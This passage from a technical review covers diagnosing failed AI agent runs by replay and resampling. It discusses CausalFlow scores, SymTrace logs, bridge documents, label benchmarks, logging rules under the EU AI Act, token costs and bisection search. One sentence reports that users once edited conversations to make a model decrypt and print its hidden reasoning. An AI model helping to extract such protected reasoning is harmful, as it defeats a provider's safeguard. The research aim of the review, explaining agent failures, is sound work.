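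Some failures can't be repaired at any single step. Causal repair averaged 13.4 points when the final state contained at least three kinds of error, compared with 73.5 when an email was missing or incomplete and a refund was missing. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a step played no part in the failure, and Shapley values are better suited to such cases.

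### Scores that count any success

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of a failed run for responsibility, without using a placebo. A language model proposes K slightly edited replacements for the step (K = 3 in the experiments). The score is 1 if at least one replacement turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

The score shows that a step can be repaired, but it rises with the number of tries even if the step is irrelevant. Suppose a run has a 6.9% chance of succeeding each time someone restarts it, whatever the replacement. The chance of at least one success in five independent tries is:

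1 − (1 − 0.069)⁵ ≈ 0.30

About 30% of irrelevant steps would then count as responsible. Replaying the original action five times as a placebo would expose the problem, because at least one of those replays would also succeed about 30% of the time.

The 6.9% comes from *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), where it is the share of 536 failed runs that were repaired by restarting them from the beginning up to three times. A run counted as repaired if any attempt succeeded. Canale and Soulis quote the figure without mentioning the three attempts. If every run had the same chance of success on each attempt, that chance would be about 2.4%, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 11%. If some runs were easier to repair than others, the five-attempt figure would be lower.

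Even at 2.4% per replacement, a method that tries three replacements at each of ten steps has about a 51% chance of at least one lucky success. The inflation in *CausalFlow* is hard to estimate because the method often doesn't rerun the rest of the task. It re-executed the edited run on a set of Python problems, but on the other three sets, a model predicted whether the edit would have changed the outcome.

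Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). Of these repairs, 354 come from the three sets with predicted outcomes, so they depend on the accuracy of those predictions. A placebo would help here too. The researchers could have the model predict the outcome of the unedited run and measure how often it wrongly predicts success.

### Restarting the whole run or only its end

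Luan and colleagues built a system called SymTrace to tell whether a repair fixed an agent's run or the run succeeded by chance. It logs every request to a model or tool, along with the response. To replay a run, it restarts the agents and answers each request from the log, as long as the request matches the recorded one. At a chosen step it stops using the log, and the agents continue with live models and tools.

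The failed runs came from three systems in which several agents work together on web tasks. Restarting a run from the beginning reproduced the original failure 68.0% of the time, while SymTrace reproduced it 80.8% of the time. The improvement was 9.8 percentage points when two or three steps came from the log and 25.7 points when at least nine did. Exact reproduction was still impossible because every step after the chosen one ran live. In one case, Wikipedia returned a page in the original run but rejected the request during the replay because there had been too many requests.

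Successful runs were unstable too. Luan and colleagues restarted 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed, even though the model's temperature was 0. A single success after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change helped. One restart reached the accepted answer by guessing. Asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, the system never found the weather records and answered 30%.

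They then tested a method that looks for suspicious steps, such as repeated actions, and restarts the run there with an instruction on what to fix. It repaired 20.15% of the failures in one try. Restarting from a random step without such evidence repaired 3.73%, and restarting from the last step repaired 1.31%. The gap is too large to come from luck alone. But the method changes both the restart point and the instruction, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Replaying from the suspicious steps without the instruction would separate the two effects.

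### Documents that redirect a search

*Bridge Evidence* replays an agent's runs with one retrieved document deleted. The agent answered 1,000 questions that each require several facts from Wikipedia. The researchers measured how each deletion changed the quality of the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of searches, then combined the three into one score. They also gave a model each document on its own and measured whether the document improved the answer.

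In one example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who had passed bills on global warming. Its first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but didn't mention her party. The passage wasn't enough to answer the question, but without it the agent wouldn't have known whose party to look up next.

Across 23,322 deletions, a document's usefulness in the replay had a rank correlation of −0.026 with its usefulness on its own. The researchers call 35.7% of the documents "bridge documents", meaning that deleting such a document made the run worse on balance, even though the document didn't help a model that read it alone.

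The example shows how the two measures can differ, but they may be more closely related than the correlation suggests. Each deletion was tested with a single comparison, and any noise remaining at temperature 0 would pull the correlation toward zero. Deleting a document also moves the ones below it up the list, which alone might change the next search. Deleting a clearly irrelevant document would show how large this effect is.

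A comparison that doesn't depend on the replays also supports the explanation that bridge documents work by supplying names. Names that helped distinguish relevant from irrelevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents.

### Action, task and step effects in coding agents

He et al. studied agents that read a bug report and look for the files that need changing. They argue that researchers often confuse three questions: what an agent will do next, how uncertain the task's result is, and whether a particular step changed the result.

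The agent's next action was partly predictable. When it moved to a file or other target it hadn't visited before, a method that used only the latest tool output included the correct target in its top three guesses 32.6% of the time. A method based on dependencies between files did so 5.8% of the time. These numbers measure the agent's habits and don't show that an action affected the result.

To study uncertainty, the researchers replayed runs from 190 points in 38 tasks, producing about 1,900 continuations in all. Results were similar in every replay for some tasks but varied widely for others. After adjusting for average performance, they found that the task accounted for 64% of the differences in variability, compared with about 20% expected by chance. A step's position in the run and the type of tool explained almost none of these differences.

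The estimated effects of individual steps were no stronger than noise. Only 5.3% of the 190 estimates were significant at the 5% level, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Variation in tool outputs can't explain this, because the researchers repeated 100 actions three times each and each action returned the same output every time.

The small number of replays is a more likely explanation. With eight continuations per point, a test on a success rate near 50% can reliably detect only differences of about 70 percentage points or more. He and colleagues scored the share of correct files found, which usually varies less than success or failure, so they could probably detect somewhat smaller differences. They also tested only about five points per run, so each estimate covers several actions. They conclude that uncertainty lies mainly in the task, not the step, but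 acknowledge that the result reflects a limit on measurement and doesn't prove that steps have no effect.

Canale and Soulis found large effects with even fewer continuations because they averaged over 62 failures and made the agent take actions chosen to fix them. Replay therefore needs far fewer continuations per run to show that a repair method works across many runs than to show which step decided the outcome of a single run.

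### Labels as a cheaper standard

Most benchmarks for diagnosing agent failures don't replay runs. A person or a model reads the record and labels the decisive step, and a diagnosis counts as correct if it matches that label. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had a language model classify 41 papers on agent failures in two separate passes. The first pass found one paper that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent from there, and the second found three.

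Labels depend on who reads the record and how much of it they see. In the study by Luan and colleagues, three trained annotators all chose the same step in 74% of failures. He and colleagues had a language model judge 70 runs, once with the later steps hidden and once with the whole record. In 59 runs, the model chose a later step when given the whole record. Across all 70, its choice moved later by an average of 54% of the run's length. With the whole record, 90% of its choices were steps that opened or revealed one of the correct files, although these made up 41% of all steps. The model apparently picked out relevant events, which may have had little effect on the result.

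A model can also score well by exploiting where the labels tend to fall. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was correct between 67% and 96% of the time on parts of the SILENT-Bench benchmark, and beat every trained method they tested there. SILENT-Bench deliberately includes many runs in which the agent leaves something out, though Canale and Soulis present these figures as typical of existing benchmarks. On the other benchmarks that Naagarajan and Streif examined, the labelled step usually falls in the middle of the run or earlier.

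Always intervening at the last step is a shortcut that works poorly under replay. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to do this, its causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Some repair remained because the last step is sometimes a good place to add a missing action.

They also ranked the models by how often each chose the step that most other models had chosen. GPT-6 Astra came first in this ranking but eighth in causal repair, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. Noise alone could produce much of this disagreement, which weakens it as evidence against labels. When the researchers split the failures into random halves, the causal repair rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.47.

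Finding where a failure began still requires labels, since a successful repair doesn't show that. One way to get reliable labels is to insert a known error into a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark with 12,326 labels made this way. Inserting the error makes the cause certain, but the error may be off-policy, and an agent may react to it differently than to its own mistakes.

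### What a log must contain

The record of a run determines which of these experiments are possible later. The table combines the requirements of the replay systems above.

| What to record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Starting files, databases and software versions | To rebuild the environment |
| The full prompt, tool descriptions, model version and settings for every model call | To continue from the same prefix |
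| Every model output and tool call, in the order they occurred | To repeat the run up to a chosen step |
| Every tool result, including errors | To check that the restored run matches |
| Any summary that replaced earlier text in the agent's context | To know what the agent could still read |
| Random draws of the model and the tools | To ask what would have happened in this particular run |

The last row matters only for counterfactuals with fixed draws, and users of hosted models usually can't obtain them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a few identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. Mahale adds that the record should identify the hardware and software that ran the model. Redrawing an action requires less, but it still requires the same model. Providers of hosted models update and withdraw them, so even a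 complete log may become impossible to replay.

When a log lacks the starting state, software can sometimes reconstruct it. *Trace2Eval* (2026) builds an environment from a coding agent's log, repeats the tool calls in order and compares the results with the originals. If the results differ, other agents add missing files or correct the setup. A match shows that the environment works for the recorded actions, but a different action might open a file that the original agent never used, and the reconstruction may not contain it.

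The law doesn't yet require such records in the European Union. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. This requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the legal news site Mondaq, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, by the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, gives the date for high-risk systems built into products as 2 August 2028.

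Mahale points out that another part of the act, Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, such as a refused loan. For about 16 months, people can demand an explanation even though nobody has to keep the log that might support it. Mahale argues that even after that, the act won't require a record of how the parts of a system influenced one another in a particular case, so a company could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to replay the decision.

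## The cost of resampling long traces

Even with a complete log, restarting a run from every step can take far more compute than the original run. A longer trace has more steps to restart from and longer rollouts from each, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the text the model has to generate. If an agent reads its whole history before every action, the amount it reads grows eightfold.

### Tokens written

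Suppose a trace has T steps of equal length and L tokens in total, and a researcher samples n rollouts from the prefix before each step. Rollouts from the start are about as long as the whole trace, while rollouts from the last prefix are only about one step long. If rollouts end, on average, where the base trace ended, their average length is about L/2:

tokens written ≈ n × T × L / 2

With steps of a fixed size s, T equals L/s and the total becomes nL²/(2s), which grows with the square of the length.

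For the average trace that Bogdan and colleagues studied, this gives 100 × 144 × 4,208 / 2, or about 30 million tokens, which is 7,200 times the length of the trace. The total for their 20 traces was probably between 600 and 700 million tokens, because the longest traces require disproportionately many. For *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues collected 1.77 billion tokens on 100 short questions with two models.

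Current models can write much longer traces. When Canale and Soulis ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest effort setting, it once wrote 93,000 tokens of reasoning about a single failed run without reaching an answer, 22 times the length of Bogdan and colleagues' average trace. At 29 tokens per sentence, resampling this trace 100 times at every sentence would take about 15 billion tokens, nearly 500 times as many as the average trace would.

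Resampling every step of an agent run with 1,000 steps and one million tokens would take about 50 billion tokens with n = 100. Tools would produce some of these tokens, so the model would only have to read them.

Resampling from the first half of the prefixes takes three quarters of the tokens, because rollouts from early steps are longest. Stopping once the answer has settled therefore saves little. If the answer settles 60% of the way through a trace, skipping the remaining 40% of the steps saves only 16% of the tokens.

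### Tokens read

The model also has to process each prefix before continuing it. For pure text, the prefixes average L/2 tokens, so the model reads about as many tokens as it writes. *Prompt caching* greatly reduces this processing, because the provider stores the results for a text and reuses them for later requests that begin with the same text. Caching suits resampling well because all n rollouts at a cut share a prefix and each prefix extends the one before.

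Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million tokens written, $8 per million read and $0.20 per million read from the cache. At these prices, resampling the average mathematics trace would cost about $1,200 for tokens written, plus about $240 for tokens read without caching, or $6 with caching. Researchers who can wait for the results can halve these prices by submitting the requests as a batch. Outside researchers can't restart this model in the middle of its reasoning, so these figures only indicate the scale of the cost.

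Reading matters far more for agents. An agent usually makes a new request for every action, and each request contains the whole run so far. The context at step j is about jL/T tokens long. There are about j cuts at or before that step, and all n rollouts from each of them pass through it. Adding this up over all steps gives:

tokens read ≈ n × T² × L / 3

Resampling the 1,000-step run would require reading about 33 trillion tokens. This would cost about $270 million at full price or $6.7 million from the cache, compared with $2 million for writing. If the step size is fixed, the amount of reading grows with the cube of the run's length.

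The table gives the costs for four Claude models. The figures for the agent run assume that the model writes all 50 billion tokens, that caching always works and that the agent never shortens its context. Storing new text in the cache costs slightly more than reading it normally.

| Model | Mathematics trace: writing | Agent run: writing | Agent run: reading from cache | Agent run: storing in cache |
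|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $1,200 | $2.0 million | $6.7 million | $0.50 million |
| Opus 5.5 | $610 | $1.0 million | $6.7 million | $0.25 million |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $300 | $0.5 million | $3.3 million | $0.13 million |
| Haiku 5.5 | $15 | $0.12 million | $1.7 million | $0.03 million |

If tools supplied four fifths of the tokens in the run, the writing cost for Fable would fall to $0.4 million, but the reading cost would stay the same. Many agents keep the context short by replacing older text with a summary. With an average context of 100,000 tokens, reading from Fable's cache would cost about $1 million.

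A slow tool call or a change of settings can erase the savings from caching. A cached text expires after five minutes, or after an hour at a higher storage price, so one slow call can force the model to process the whole context again at full price. Changing the reasoning settings has the same effect. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* shows a conversation in which a larger reasoning budget on the third request made the software store all 1,370 cached tokens again. Newer Claude models also keep their earlier reasoning in the context, and Anthropic charges for it as input on each later request.

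### Tools and waiting time

The rollouts from the 1,000-step run contain n × T²/2 actions, or 50 million. If each action takes 12 seconds, including the time to generate it, running them one after another would take about 19 years. Running 1,000 rollouts at a time would reduce this to about a week. Further parallel computing could not reduce it below 3.3 hours, because a rollout from the start has to carry out its 1,000 steps in order.

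The computers that run the tools are a minor expense. At Anthropic's price of $0.05 per hour for a container, the 19 years of container time cost about $8,300. Paid tools can cost more. If one action in ten were a web search at $10 per thousand, the searches would add $50,000. Restoring each starting point by repeating the earlier actions would double the number of tool calls, so saved snapshots are better for long runs.

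### Fewer cuts and shorter rollouts

Cutting before every tenth step takes a tenth of the computation, but it measures only the combined effect of each ten steps. Smoothing makes up for some of the lost precision. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that it reduces the number of rollouts needed by a factor of about 4 while identifying forking points just as accurately.

A researcher can also stop each rollout early and score an outcome that can be observed by then. If the agent in the 1,000-step run continues for only 20 steps after each cut and the researcher checks whether it has read the refund policy, the total cost with Fable falls from about $9.2 million to $0.3 million.

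The researcher has then measured the step's effect on reading the policy and still has to connect that to success. Suppose a step raises the chance of reading the policy from 40% to 90%, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time after reading it and 20% of the time otherwise. The step then raises the chance of success by 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, but only if it affects success in no other way and the two success rates are the same with and without the step. If the step also makes the agent forget to email the customer, this calculation would overstate its benefit. Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure a drug's effect on blood pressure instead of on heart attacks.

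Early stopping causes a different problem when the researcher still wants the final answer, because rollouts that reach the length limit have no answer to score. If the researcher drops them, the estimate covers only rollouts that finish within the limit. If the researcher counts them as failures, a step that makes the model check its work more carefully may seem harmful.

Using a smaller model can cut the cost much further. For short prompts, Haiku 5.5 costs one-eightieth as much as Fable 5.2 per token written. Canale and Soulis say that continuations with a frontier agent would need 10 to 100 times as much computation as those with the small agents they studied. However, results from resampling with a smaller model describe only that model.

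### One rollout per step over many traces

Resampling an average mathematics trace with n = 1 takes about 300,000 tokens, so resampling 100 traces with n = 1 takes as many tokens as resampling one trace with n = 100. Generating the extra base traces adds little, since each is about 4,200 tokens long.

Macar and colleagues used this design for their 16,000 résumé traces. It requires traces whose sentences are similar enough to group. Sentences in the résumé traces could be grouped because the model kept making the same points about the same few candidates. Sentences from 100 unrelated mathematics problems would be harder to group, except into broad categories such as plans or self-checks.

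A developer who wants to know why one agent run deleted a customer's files can't use this design, because the answer depends on that run.

### Choosing where to spend rollouts

Drawing the same number of samples from every prefix wastes computation on long stretches where nothing changes. Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the computation it requires, and they expect that choosing which positions to resample most would reduce it substantially. Bigelow and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical experimental design, but neither group tested its proposal.

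One simple rule takes account of noise and price. To make the average variance of the prefix values as small as possible for a fixed budget, the number of rollouts at each prefix should be proportional to:

√(V(1 − V) / cost of one rollout)

A rollout from three quarters of the way through a trace takes a quarter as much compute as one from the start, so the later prefix should get twice as many rollouts. A prefix with a value of 0.98 should get about 28% as many rollouts as one with a value of 0.50. If all the values are similar and only the lengths differ, the rule saves just 11% or so of the compute compared with sampling every prefix equally.

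Sampling in two stages uses even fewer tokens. For the average mathematics trace, 10 rollouts from each prefix take about 3 million tokens. The researcher could then pick the five steps with the largest apparent effects and sample 580 new rollouts on each side of each step, which takes about 12 million more. Together, the two stages use half as many tokens as 100 rollouts from every prefix, and they can detect an effect of 0.10 at the chosen steps, compared with about 0.20 for 100 rollouts.

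Resampling in stages saves compute, but the first stage misses some influential steps. With 10 rollouts per prefix and values near 0.5, the difference between two neighbouring prefixes has a standard error of 0.22, so the first stage can easily miss a step with an effect of 0.15. Smoothing the first-stage results or using a predictor of importance that takes little compute would help.

Adding rollouts at a step until its effect becomes significant makes a false positive more likely, because each check of the result is another chance for one to occur. The researcher should fix the number of rollouts in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks.

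Canale and Soulis avoid the search by having a language model pick the step. Each diagnosis needs only 10 continuations, including the placebo, whereas five continuations from every step of an average run would take 330. The method is a good way to test a proposed repair, but it finds only steps that the diagnosing model picks.

### Bisection

Programmers often look for the change that broke a program by testing the version halfway through its history, then halfway through the part that must contain the fault, and so on. The same search works on prefix values:

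1. Estimate the value at the start of the trace. The value at the end is the trace's own score.
2. Estimate the value at the midpoint.
3. Keep the half in which the value changed more, and repeat until one step remains.

A trace of 1,000 steps needs about 10 rounds. With 100 rollouts per prefix, the search takes about 1,100 rollouts instead of 100,000. This reduces the cost for the long agent run from $9.2 million to roughly $100,000. The exact cost depends on which prefixes the search samples from, because rollouts from early prefixes are longer.

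Bisection finds the right step if that step causes the entire change, but if several steps are influential, it may find a minor one. The table gives the true values for two invented traces of eight steps each.

| Trace | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

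In trace A, the value rises by 0.45 in the first half and 0.35 in the second, so bisection keeps the first half. It ends at step 1 or 2, each with an advantage of 0.15, and never reaches step 6, which has an advantage of 0.35.

In trace B, the model makes a serious mistake at step 2 (an effect of −0.40) and corrects it at step 3 (+0.40). The two effects cancel, so the value at the midpoint is the same as at the start, and the search moves to the second half and finds step 7. It misses steps 2 and 3 even if every estimate is exact.

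Bisection also returns a step when no single step caused the change in value. If the value climbs evenly over 1,000 steps, the search ends at one of them more or less at random. Du and colleagues found such gradual changes in most incorrect responses with reasoning mode on, so this could happen often. A researcher should sample new rollouts on both sides of the chosen step before reporting it.

Noise can lead the search into the wrong half, and the search never backtracks. This is most likely when both halves contain about the same amount of change, in which case either is worth searching. The risk is greater in later rounds if little change remains, because noise then determines which half appears to contain more of it.

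A better version starts with a coarse grid, for example 16 evenly spaced prefixes, and then bisects every interval in which the value changes substantially. It can find several influential steps, and it misses a drop in value and a recovery only if both are in the same interval. For most long agent runs, this is probably the best compromise between compute and coverage.

### Value estimates in training

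Researchers developed many of these savings for training models, where they need value estimates for huge numbers of steps. *Math-Shepherd* either labels a step as good if at least one of several completions reaches the right answer, or scores the step by the share of completions that do. The first rule has the same weakness as the score in *CausalFlow*, because sampling more completions makes a step more likely to count as good.

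*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented OmegaPRM, which used bisection to find the first mistake in a solution. If none of the rollouts from the midpoint reach the right answer, the method searches the first half, and otherwise it searches the second. This works if mistakes are hard to recover from. A model that often corrects itself will reach the right answer from a prefix that already contains an error, and the search will then move past that error.

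Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method called pivotal token search. It divides a solution into parts and keeps dividing any part across which the chance of success changes by more than a threshold. The search stops at single tokens, which the developers used to teach the model to prefer helpful tokens over harmful ones. Because the search examines every part with a large change, it would find step 6 in trace A, but it could miss the mistake and correction in trace B.

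*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) estimates values during reinforcement learning with a handful of rollouts from each step instead of the usual separate network. The errors in these estimates average out over many training examples, so a number of rollouts that works well in training may be far too small for explaining a single trace.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation these estimates require. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates advantages for segments of text instead of single steps, and for long reasoning it arranges the samples in a tree so branches share their opening text. In 2026, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* applied replays to training coding agents.

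### Who can continue a model's reasoning

Every design above needs a model that can continue a text the researcher supplies. Commercial providers call this *prefilling* when the text is the start of the model's own reply. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, Claude models that support prefilling continue directly from the supplied text, and the others return an error. Anthropic's *Errors* lists Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 among the models that don't support it, and Anthropic says Fable 5 and 5.1 don't either.

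Users can't see the full reasoning either. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, they can't turn reasoning off on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, and the software returns either a summary of it or no text. The full reasoning comes back in encrypted blocks, which users include in later requests so that the model can build on it. Anthropic charges for these hidden tokens as output. An outside researcher therefore pays for the reasoning but can't cut it off after a chosen sentence and resample from there.

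Since August 2026, Anthropic has also restricted changes to the text around these blocks. According to its *Preserved thinking*, a block works only if the instructions, tools and earlier messages are exactly as they were when the model produced it. Otherwise the request fails or the software removes the block. The rule applies to every account for Fable 5.2 and to newer accounts for several other models.

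Anthropic explains the change in a customer article also titled *Preserved thinking*. Users could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, and then train other models on that reasoning.

Some experiments on agents remain possible under these rules. A researcher can resend a run unchanged up to a given action and have the model choose again, since nothing before the reasoning blocks has changed. Forcing a different action at that point should also work, because Anthropic allows another company's model to take a turn at the end of a conversation without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning.

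A researcher cannot change one step and keep the later ones as recorded, because the change comes before the later reasoning blocks. This rules out measuring direct effects and testing most of the combinations needed for Shapley values, unless the researcher removes the later reasoning, in which case the model would continue from a different prefix.

Replaying someone else's run is harder still. For Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it. In any other account, the software drops the reasoning and continues without an error. An outside investigator could therefore believe that a replay started from the full recorded prefix when the reasoning was missing. The response can list the dropped blocks, so the investigator should check that list before trusting the result.

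Other providers also limit where a continuation can start. Moonshot AI lets users of Kimi K3.1 Pro send back an unfinished answer along with the reasoning that preceded it, and the model continues the answer. If the cut falls within the reasoning, the model starts again from the beginning. Researchers can therefore use this feature to study steps in the answer but not steps in the reasoning. In documentation from March 2026, Alibaba Cloud says that its continuation feature doesn't work with models in reasoning mode.

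Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own computers have none of these restrictions. They can cut the reasoning anywhere, insert any text, save the random draws and keep using the same version of the model. Canale and Soulis took 66% of their failed runs from open-weight agents, partly because the continuations are easier to reproduce. This freedom also helps explain why nearly all sentence-level experiments on reasoning have used open models, most of them much smaller than the best commercial ones.
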